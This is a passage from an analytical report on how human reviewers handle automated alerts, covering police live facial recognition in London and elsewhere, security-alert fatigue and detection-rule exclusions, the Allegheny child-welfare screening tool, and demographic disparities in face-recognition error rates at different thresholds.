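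In the worked example from probability theory, 90 of 190 alerts are true, so precision is 47%. The reviewer accepts 60 true alerts and 21 false ones. A reviewer who judged precision only from the people officers stopped would estimate it at 74% and accept too many alerts. If the reviewer counted the dismissed alerts too, and assumed they were all false, as police statistics do under the College of Policing's definitions, the estimate would fall to 32% and the reviewer would dismiss too many.

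Bad experiences could bias reviewers further. A reviewer might remember one humiliating mistaken stop better than ten routine arrests, and dismiss more alerts than even the low figure would justify. More experience does not correct these errors if reviewers never learn whether the alerts they dismissed were correct.

### Alarms that usually prove false

The research on alarms concerns a simpler decision, whether to respond at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms are common in safety work because designers set thresholds low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. Frequent false alarms can then reduce people's trust, making them respond more slowly and less often.

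In probability matching, one version of the cry-wolf effect, people respond to alarms about as often as past alarms have proved true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alarms are true and a person responds to 10% of them at random. On average, the person will miss 90 true alarms and respond to 90 false ones, a total of 180 errors. Ignoring every alarm would produce 100 errors, but it would be a poor policy if a missed alarm were much worse than a wasted response.

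But a person who looks at the evidence could also respond to 10% of alarms and choose exactly the right ones, so a response rate that matches precision doesn't show that someone is guessing.

Experiments with warnings for drivers have had mixed results. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false warnings, while others found similar compliance despite different false alarm rates. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. One earlier study found a benefit from false warnings, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it failed to warn them of a real danger.

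That benefit is relevant to watchlists, because people who distrust a system are less likely to treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety. Officers who know that the cameras make mistakes may keep watching the crowd for people the software has missed. They could also dismiss true alerts, so whether their distrust reduces harm depends on how many targets they find without the system's help. We can't tell this from the driving experiments, since drivers usually watch the road anyway, while an operator may have little chance of spotting a wanted stranger unaided.

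### Too many alerts for the time available

The burden can be heavy in computer security, where software checks activity logs and sends suspicious events to analysts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Real attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason.

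If ten analysts each worked an eight-hour shift and had to examine every alert, they would have about 12 seconds per alert on the quietest day and 2 on the busiest. No one can investigate a suspected break-in in 2 seconds, so analysts have to leave most alerts to automatic sorting, examine only a sample, or reduce the number that the system raises.

Time pressure can lead people to accept more alerts instead of dismissing more. According to *Understanding face matching*, people who compare faces under time pressure get worse at noticing mismatches. Lack of sleep has the same effect, and long sessions can too, while accuracy on true matches stays largely stable. A tired watchlist reviewer may therefore accept more false alerts, which would resemble stronger automation bias. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had only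 10 seconds.

To predict the effect of overwork, an agency should look at what happens by default to alerts that nobody has time to judge, as well as at the reviewers. If an operator is busy when a camera alert arrives, the person it flagged walks away, so the delay works as a dismissal. A security alert that stays at the bottom of a queue is also effectively dismissed. But if a benefits system automatically suspended a payment until someone cleared the alert, a staff shortage would prolong the harm to claimants who had done nothing wrong.

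### Telling alert fatigue from good judgement

Reviewers who dismiss most alerts may be right to do so, although people often cite a high dismissal rate as evidence of alert fatigue. In the security centre, legitimate business activity triggered nearly half of the alerts, and an analyst would have been right to dismiss all of these even though the detection software had worked as intended. Whether the analyst should also have dismissed alerts about failed attacks would depend on whether the centre wanted to find attackers who might try again.

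The worked example with only 10 targets in the crowd has 9 true alerts and 100 false ones. If both errors are equally harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.25 who applies the best criterion will dismiss about 99% of alerts, including eight of the nine true ones. If a missed target is ten times as bad as a false intervention, the same reviewer should dismiss about 72% and will find six of the nine. Neither dismissal rate results from fatigue or carelessness. But dismissing 99% in the second case would do serious harm, so a dismissal rate can't be judged without knowing the precision of the alerts and how harmful each kind of error is.

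When hospital software warns about a dangerous prescription, doctors may override the warning because they no longer read the warnings, or because the patient has safely taken the same drugs together for years. The override rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a hospital can learn much more by asking pharmacists to check afterwards whether the overrides were appropriate. But even the share of appropriate overrides can be misleading when few warnings are true.

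Suppose a hospital's software gives 1,000 warnings, of which 60 concern a real danger. Doctors override 900 warnings, including 50 of the 60 real ones. The pharmacists would find that 850 of the overrides, or 94%, were appropriate, although doctors had ignored 83% of the real dangers. At another hospital with the same override rate, doctors might have accepted all 60 real warnings. The pharmacists can measure this difference only if they also examine the warnings that doctors accepted and calculate the share of real dangers that doctors ignored.

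To establish fatigue, an agency would need evidence that reviewers dismiss more true alerts after seeing many false ones, or late in a shift, than when fresh. The true alerts would need to be similarly difficult at each point, because a run of poor photographs could cause the same increase in dismissals. The best evidence comes from a set of cases whose answers are already known. Evans and colleagues used such a set to compare radiologists' performance on the same cancers in two settings. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that planting known targets can itself reduce misses, mainly for the type of target planted.

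A fall in d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish real targets from false alarms, would point to a problem, since no change in the precision of alerts can justify it. But fatigue could also make reviewers require more evidence before confirming an alert, even if d′ stays the same. An agency would still have to check whether that stricter standard suits the precision of its alerts and the harm from a missed target.

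### Exclusions that silence alerts permanently

People who receive too many false alerts can change the system to stop them. In computer security, they add exceptions to a detection rule, which is the pattern that the software looks for in the records. For example, one rule detects programs that read the part of a Windows computer's memory from which attackers steal passwords. In 2021, a maintainer added an ordinary Windows program to that rule's exceptions because it kept setting off false alerts.

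Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how such exclusions accumulate in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They analysed 8,234 changes to rules over nine years and found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions had ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average number of net exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection doesn't explain the accumulation.

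Most exclusions also lasted, with an estimated 86.7% still in force after three years. Most withdrawals happened within six months. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, plausibly, that exclusions last because people usually reconsider a rule in response to an alert it has raised, and an exclusion stops the alerts that might have made them reconsider it.

A long-lasting exclusion may be correct, because a legitimate program can stay legitimate for years. The danger depends on whether an attacker can imitate that program. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename. Another 33% required permission to write to a protected folder, as the password rule's exception did. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting any review with the 12% that are easy to satisfy and broad in what they allow.

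Maintainers did not seem to revisit exclusions sooner when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular technique. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 remained in force, about the same proportion as for other rules. With so few cases, the comparison could miss a moderate difference. The method for identifying exclusions was also imperfect. One of the two authors checked its results and confirmed about 83% of them. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so the figures may not hold for a single company that adjusts its own rules.

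Still, exclusions can cause harm that no measure of reviewers' performance would detect. An exclusion prevents every later alert of the same kind, in every organisation that copies the rule, and leaves nothing for reviewers to assess. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert misses only one attack, and the record of that alert can still be checked. A police force could create the same problem as an exclusion by removing a photograph from its watchlist because it resembled too many passers-by. The operators' acceptance rates and the precision of the alerts might both improve, even though the cameras would no longer find the person in that photograph.

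## Alert counts from systems in use

Several police forces publish how many faces their cameras have scanned, how many alerts followed and how many of the alerts were wrong. These counts can show how often alerts are true in practice, which laboratory experiments cannot. They are less informative about reviewers, because most forces report only the final result and not which of the software's mistakes an operator caught.

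### How often alerts are true

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and wrongly flagged ten people. The force calls this a false alert rate of 0.0003%. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives a total of 2,077 alerts from 203 deployments, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. An operator judging an alert needs the 0.5% figure, because the force's rate measures how likely a passer-by is to be flagged by mistake.

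The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from January to mid-October 2026 but gives no totals. Its rows add up to about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, from roughly 4.6 million faces. Some rows contain errors, but too few to change the totals much. For example, one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge is listed as a rate of 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure.

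British Transport Police began a six-month facial recognition pilot at London railway stations in February 2026. By June, their cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. These numbers come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper Metro.

| Cameras | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were true |
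|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | About 3 | 99.5% |
| London streets, Jan to Oct 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,880 | 17 | About 4 | 99.4% |
| Western Australia, June to Oct 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 6.5 | 96.9% |
| London stations, Feb to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | About 3 | 0% |

The station cameras produced false alerts about as often as the cameras on London's streets. They look like a failure in the last column because they produced no true alerts. On the streets, about one passer-by in 1,500 set off a true alert, and at that rate the station cameras would have produced more than 200.

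A single false alert is also very weak evidence about the software. The underlying rate of false alerts at the stations could plausibly be anywhere from one in 60,000 faces to one in 13 million.

### Who walks past, and who is on the list

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during Live Facial Recognition pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, produced one false alert while more than 470,000 people walked past. The cameras led to more than 170 arrests. If each arrest followed a separate true alert, over 99% of alerts were true. An officer in Croydon and an officer at Euston station could therefore look at equally convincing pairs of photographs and have good reason to reach different conclusions.

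The length of the watchlist probably explains part of the difference. The Metropolitan Police's lists held about 17,000 to 19,000 images for most of 2026, while British Transport Police typically use several hundred to a few thousand. But a list a tenth as long should still have produced about 20 true alerts at the stations if the people on it were as likely to walk past the cameras, so they were evidently less likely to. Of the offences linked to the Croydon arrests, 61% had taken place in Croydon, so the cameras there stood where many of the wanted people already spent time. British Transport Police describe the public they police as a "transient population".

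Figures from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) also suggest that a longer list produces more alerts. In eight deployments in November and December 2025, about one passer-by in 4,900 set off an alert when the list held fewer than 3,000 images, compared with about one in 2,200 when it held more than 9,000. None of these alerts was false. Only two of the deployments used the longer lists, though, and both were in the city centre shortly before Christmas.

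The share of alerts that are true depends on who is in the crowd, even when the watchlist hardly changes. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 110,000 faces on Brixton Road over three days and about the same number in Leicester Square over four. Brixton produced 75 alerts and Leicester Square, which is full of tourists, produced 18. None was false. At the force's average rate of false alerts, about 99.5% of alerts in Brixton and about 98% in Leicester Square would be true in the long run.

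Alert rates differ even more between large events. Over the August bank holiday weekend of 2026, cameras in the streets around Notting Hill scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian Police Force scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts. Alerts were 11 times as frequent in Notting Hill. The Australian force does not give the number of false alerts at the show, but at the average rate for its whole trial, there would have been one or two.

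Across the whole Western Australian trial, true alerts were about a third as frequent as in London, and false alerts were about twice as frequent. The lower rate of true alerts therefore accounts for more of the difference in precision than the higher rate of false alerts does. Some of the difference in false alert rates could be due to chance, because there were only nine false alerts in Australia and ten in London.

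A short trial with no errors can be weak evidence that a system's error rate is low. The Home Office tested live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead in Wales in November 2025, and Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no incorrect alerts. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 2,500, about a hundred times London's rate, would still have had roughly a 5% chance of producing no false alerts across 7,500 faces.

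### What review of the images removed

Officers did not stop four of the ten people whom London's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. They spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none of them. (Eight of the ten were Black, the BBC reported.)

If operators dismissed all four alerts after looking at the images, they accepted the other six of the ten, or 60%. Untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. With only ten cases, the operators' long-run rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% is higher than the volunteers' rate. The operators may have had a harder task, since the force's strict threshold should leave only very close look-alikes. They may also have accepted more than six, because an officer can lose someone in the crowd after the operator accepts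 the alert.

Image review therefore spared at most four people a stop that year. To know whether it reduced harm, we would also need to know how many true alerts operators dismissed. If a missed target is as harmful as a wrongful stop, four mistaken dismissals among roughly 2,070 true alerts, or 0.2%, would cancel the benefit. People in face-matching experiments reject a far larger share of true pairs, although the experimenters often chose difficult pairs.

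Nobody knows how many true alerts London's operators dismissed, because police statistics normally record them as false. The four people officers did not stop could include someone who was on the watchlist.

The 2026 register is harder to interpret because it has separate columns for "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" false alerts but does not define them. Under the College of Policing's definitions, a false alert is unconfirmed if the operator dismisses it, because no one has spoken to the person. The register lists all 17 false alerts as confirmed. If the force followed those definitions, operators dismissed no alerts in more than nine months, officers spoke to all 17 people, and reviewing the images prevented no wrongful stops. But the force may use "confirmed" more loosely, for instance when staff examine the images afterwards and agree that they show different people.

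The evidence on street identity checks is clearer. Officers spoke to six people whom the cameras had wrongly flagged in 2024 and 2025, and arrested none of them. The Western Australian Police Force does not report whether its officers stopped any of the nine people its cameras wrongly flagged, so we can't make the same comparison there.

### Alerts that match the right person for no purpose

Police count an alert as true if it identifies the right person, even if there was no reason to stop them. In the 2026 London register, about 52% of alerts led to an arrest and 11% to some other outcome. The remaining 37% or so ended in "no action", a term the register does not define. Many of these alerts probably concerned people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stopped and found to be obeying their conditions. A police force might consider such checks worthwhile,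 but other people may have been on the list by mistake or because their entries were out of date.

There is also some doubt about how the force decides that an alert is true. Big Brother Watch has observed deployments where officers did not stop people who set off an alert, and it reports that the police sometimes recorded these matches as true without further checks. The 2026 register lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all 50 were false, about 97.7% of the year's alerts would still be true, so the overall figure would change little.

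Outdated lists are a more serious problem for image review. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes a person whom officers stopped in Romford, in east London, after a correct match. The courts had already dealt with the case, and the person was no longer wanted. The same person walked past again 78 minutes later and set off another alert. Comparing the photographs could not have revealed that the list was out of date, because both showed the same face. A reviewer would have needed an up-to-date record of the case.

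### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six Metropolitan Police deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control room while officers decided which alerts to believe, so their study records those decisions, which the later police totals leave out. The software was much less accurate then, and its threshold was 0.55, compared with 0.64 today.

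Officers judged 26 of the 42 analysable alerts credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 8 were the right person and 14 were not. At least 19% of the alerts were therefore correct, compared with 36% of the stops, so review nearly doubled precision.

Officers became more sceptical with practice. They accepted the first seven alerts in the study, only one of which was correct. They then dismissed an alert for the first time, because the watchlist photograph showed a much older woman.

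| Period | Alerts | Judged credible | People stopped | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first dismissal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Afterwards | 35 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

The improvement may not be due to practice alone, since the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed. But officers made many wrong stops, and each one gave them immediate, memorable feedback. Operators today see too few false alerts to have much chance of learning this way.

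Fussey and Murray also recorded one case that would normally be missing from police statistics. At the second Romford deployment, the control room dismissed an alert, but officers on the street had received it on a handheld device and stopped the person anyway. The match was correct, and they made an arrest. In Soho, an officer left the van to stop a man while colleagues were starting to think he was the wrong age to be the person on the list. That match was also correct. If the officers had waited for the control room in both cases, they would probably have missed two of the eight people they correctly identified.

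A stricter threshold would have done better than the reviewers in Soho and Romford, where Fussey and Murray list the similarity score of every alert. Officers stopped 17 people, 8 of whom were correctly matched and 9 of whom were not. Seven alerts scored 0.61 or more; six were true, and officers dismissed the other. A threshold of 0.61 with no review of the images would therefore have produced six of the eight correct matches and at most one stop of the wrong person. This calculation favors the threshold because it uses the best cut-off chosen after seeing the results, and there were few cases. But it suggests that the police could have avoided most of the wrongful stops without more careful review.

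Later figures also suggest that the software and its settings caused most of the difference in false alert rates. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site SW Londoner. Better review could not have caused this drop, because an alert counts as false whether or not the operator dismisses it.

### A presumption to intervene

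Fussey and Murray conclude that officers had a "presumption to intervene", meaning that they tended to stop people unless they had a clear reason not to. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed out a description while they were still discussing whether the match was credible. This gave them more time to think and helped the officers outside keep the person in sight. Every time this happened, officers tried to stop the person, even when those in the control room decided against the match. At one deployment, the team also adopted a rule to intervene when officers in the van disagreed.

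The handheld devices strengthened this tendency. The force intended them partly as a second check, so that an officer on the street could compare the images with the person and call off a mistaken stop. But street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they often overruled its decisions to let someone go. At the second Romford deployment, their decisions led to at least five interventions, two based on correct matches and three on wrong ones.

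In effect, either reviewer could trigger a stop, although the second check was meant to require both to agree. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each accepts 67% of true alerts and 21% of false ones, like the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. Police will act on 45% of true alerts and 4% of false ones if both reviewers must agree, but on 89% and 38% if either is enough. Adding a second reviewer under the "either" rule therefore causes more wrongful stops than using one reviewer. Real reviewers don't judge independently, which would narrow the gap between the two rules but not reverse it.

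Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. Officers' briefings offer some support for this. Officers heard that human judgement was critical, but one officer also told them that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* summarises a later academic paper on British police trials. The researchers found that officers were more likely to believe an alert with a higher score. On different dates, officers judged between 33% and 100% of matches credible, although no more than 44% proved correct on any date. The researchers also saw officers discount alerts after a false one, which is closer to the cry-wolf effect than to automation bias.

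Time pressure and long quiet spells may also explain the errors, alongside automation bias. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person would pass them within seconds, and an operator who hesitated would lose the chance to act. The second deployment there produced one alert in ten hours, and officers stopped the wrong person. Fussey and Murray describe how the alert turned boredom into sudden activity, and they suggest measuring whether officers believe an alert more readily after a long quiet spell. That question matters more now that alerts are rarer. In 2026, London's cameras raised about ten alerts per deployment, or roughly one every half hour, and those at the railway stations raised one in about four months.

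Officers may also have thought that letting a dangerous person go was much worse than stopping an innocent one. If all the unverified alerts were false, there were about four false alerts for each true one. An officer who could not tell from the images whether a match was right should then have intervened only if missing a target was more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful stop. Some officers may well have believed it was, but that is difficult to defend for the people on the watchlists who were wanted for less serious offences.

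Fussey, Murray and Amy Stevens recommended to a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police monitor how often, and in what circumstances, staff decide against the tool, according to Computer Weekly. The published registers still don't give this information in a usable form. No police force appears to have randomised its review, for example by sending alerts straight to street officers at some deployments and through an operator at others, then comparing the numbers of wrongful stops and arrests. Without that comparison, police can report how many false alerts led to an arrest, but not how many more would have done so without the operator.

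### Staff who could look up the records

A software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania created conditions closer to an experiment. The tool gives each report of child abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, it labels an investigation "mandatory", although staff can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. After Allegheny County introduced the tool in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

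Staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of an error. They overruled wrong labels more often than correct ones, but still accepted most of the wrong ones. The difference between wrong and correct labels must be somewhat larger than 9 percentage points, because the 66% includes the wrong ones. Many of the errors were small, and a child whose correct score was just under the limit might well have needed an investigation, so a wrong label was not necessarily a false alert.

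Staff corrected scores that were too low much more reliably. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good ones, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

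Unlike watchlist operators, Allegheny's staff had to decide about every report, labeled or not, so they still considered children with low scores.

They also had much better information than a watchlist operator, because they had heard the caller's account and could search the county's records themselves. The fault affected the score's inputs but not the records, so staff could see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They add that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that people who start with the tool already in place might not do as well.

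This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes when they can consult the underlying records. Every worker had this access, so the evidence does not show how much it contributed. The fault affected families for whom the missing entries should have been more than zero, so it was not random, and those families may have differed from others in ways that staff noticed during the call.

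Staff may also have paid little attention to the scores. Someone who ignored them completely would also appear to correct the wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues reject this explanation because behaviour changed when the tool was introduced. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But after the tool's introduction, staff investigated about the same share of these cases whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the displayed score had little influence on decisions about the most serious cases. The tool may have changed how staff worked in general, perhaps by drawing their attention to parts of the records they had overlooked.

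The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but it chose them somewhat better. The share of investigated reports in which the family neither received services nor already had an open case fell from 63% to 56%. If nothing else changed at the same time, about 70 fewer families in every 1,000 investigated went through the process for no evident benefit. These figures compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not. No figures exist for the tool working alone, because staff made all of these decisions.

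## Error rates that differ between groups, before and after review

Overall figures like those from London and Allegheny County can hide large differences between groups. A system may raise few false alerts in total and still raise most of them on one group of people. Review may reduce, preserve or increase that imbalance. For face recognition in Britain, testers have measured the system's contribution to the imbalance in some detail, but the reviewers' contribution must mostly be inferred from other kinds of work.

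### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. In 3,914 searches, the images included none of the volunteer, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong candidate.

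| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. That ratio is very uncertain, because the rate for white subjects, 0.04%, represents about one search. But at 0.75, where there were many more errors, the rate for Black subjects was still ten times as high.

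The same threshold produces different error rates because pairs of strangers get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the first group's average. About 1 pair in 740 will cross it. If the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher, about 1 pair in 160 will cross it. This modest difference in averages makes the error rate nearly five times as high because only scores at the extreme end of each curve cross the threshold.

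Error rates may differ between groups because the training data represent some groups better than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that more balanced data can reduce the problem, but developers struggle to audit collections of millions of images taken from the internet. Researchers also don't yet know how much of the difference comes from skin tone and how much from facial structure.

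Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer for every group but can increase the ratio between the groups' rates. In the bell-curve example, raising it by one standard deviation cuts the rates to about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 4,300 but raises the ratio from under five to more than seven. The laboratory found the same pattern between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80, where the gap between Black and white subjects fell from 39 percentage points to about 5 while the ratio rose from 4 to nearly 140. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the groups still differed in missed targets. The algorithm found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects who were in the database.

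A false positive puts people whose custody photographs are in the database at risk, since the police don't yet know who is in the image they are searching with. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in that image. The National Physical Laboratory also calculated which groups the top wrong candidates would come from, at a threshold of 0.70, if the people police searched for had the same mix of groups as the people they arrest. Black women would account for 9% of these candidates, although they make up about 1% of arrests across the six groups it considered.

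That calculation assumes a database with equal numbers of photographs from each group. If the real database resembles recent arrests, it holds nearly 70 times as many photographs of white men as of Black women, so white men would account for a larger share of the wrong candidates than in the test. The laboratory's results show that the algorithm treats groups differently, but they don't measure how many people in each group police have wrongly considered as suspects.

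### The threshold that police chiefs raised and then lowered

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public learned of the problem, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

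At the recent rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches giving a result each month. Whether the higher threshold did more good than harm depends on how many of the lost results were correct. Suppose the images were as clear as the laboratory's and the higher threshold was 0.90, which let through no false positives and found 92% of the people in the database. Then only about 15 in every 100 searches were for someone in the database. Of the 56 that used to give a result, about 41 would have given only wrong candidates.

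But images from shop cameras and doorbells are often much worse than those used in the laboratory. Poor images can lower the score of a true match, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct candidates too. The forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited benefit, which is consistent with this. An audit of the lost results could have shown whether this happened. The published account of the council's documents gives the number of leads but not how many were correct.

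The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists what threshold police now use, but the government's *Summary* reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reached that rate. If the same is true in police use, police are working in the range where false positive rates differ most visibly between groups.

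Officials have relied on human review to justify this. The *Summary* expresses confidence that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias, because a trained user and then an investigating officer must assess any match. A Home Office spokesperson also told Wilding and Boffey that there was "human involvement in every step of the process". The laboratory did not test this protection, and its report explicitly excludes any correction of bias by operators from its scope.

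Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. Inspectors later found that some investigators had acted on possible matches without enough corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

The secrecy also limited outside checks. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner, called it disappointing that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In Preston, Lowe and colleagues' *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, the local officials who oversee police forces described "a concerning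 in-built bias".

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm's false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. For human review to cancel that difference, reviewers would have to accept wrong matches for Black women about a hundredth as often as for white women. Even if the difference remained, review could greatly reduce the number of people wrongly investigated in both groups.

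### A test that found no significant difference

Essex Police use different software, made by Corsight, for live watchlists. They paused deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, as Biometric Update reported in *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force had earlier planned to set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software. Algorithms use different scoring scales, so a threshold that suits one can be meaningless for another.

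The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reported a more favourable result for Essex. It used the same 401 volunteers, most of whom walked past cameras ten times each on busy streets in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the false alert rates did not differ significantly between groups.

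| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.33% | No |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% | No |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% | Yes |

The result at 55 comes from only three people. Two were Black, compared with 28% of the volunteers, which would happen by chance about one time in five. But three people are far too few to rule out a large disparity. The differences at 50 and 45 are in the same direction, so the disparity more likely persisted at 55, with too few cases to measure it, than disappeared.

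Under the laboratory's definition, a system can count as equitable even if its error rates differ between groups. It can pass if the test finds no statistically significant difference, which a smaller test is less likely to find. It can also pass with a significant difference if the consequences are minor. For example, the laboratory considers the software equitable at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 1,800 people, although no white volunteer set off a false alert and the expected false alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 3,700. That rate meets the police guideline of fewer than 1 in 1,000.

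There is a good case for considering the absolute rate too. The percentages in the table come from a watchlist of 180,000, and a list of 1,800 should produce about a hundredth as many false alerts. At 55, the overall rate would then be about 1 in 57,000. A large ratio between two tiny rates may affect very few people at a single deployment, but it could still matter across millions of scans, particularly if the same people regularly pass the cameras.

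The groups may also differ in how often the system recognises people who are on the list. In a field test with paid actors, University of Cambridge researchers found that the Essex system correctly identified only 50.7% of listed people at a threshold of 55, and that it was more likely to identify men and Black participants. In the laboratory's test, it identified 89% overall, including 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, though the differences between groups were not significant. Review cannot correct any such disparity, because the people the system misses raise no alert.

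By March 2026, Essex Police had revised their policies and updated the software, and were preparing to resume deployments, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

### Eight of ten false alerts in London

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police use. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no significant imbalance at a threshold of 0.6, but significantly more false positives among Black subjects at 0.58 and 0.56. The force now uses 0.64, so the test gives no direct evidence of bias at the current setting. However, eight of the ten people the force's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. According to the BBC, the force said this was a very small sample and the imbalances were not statistically significant.

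Ten false alerts are a small sample. If each had the same chance of involving a Black person, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A small sample can still provide strong evidence if the result is lopsided enough, but whether this one does depends on the share of Black people among those who walked past the cameras.

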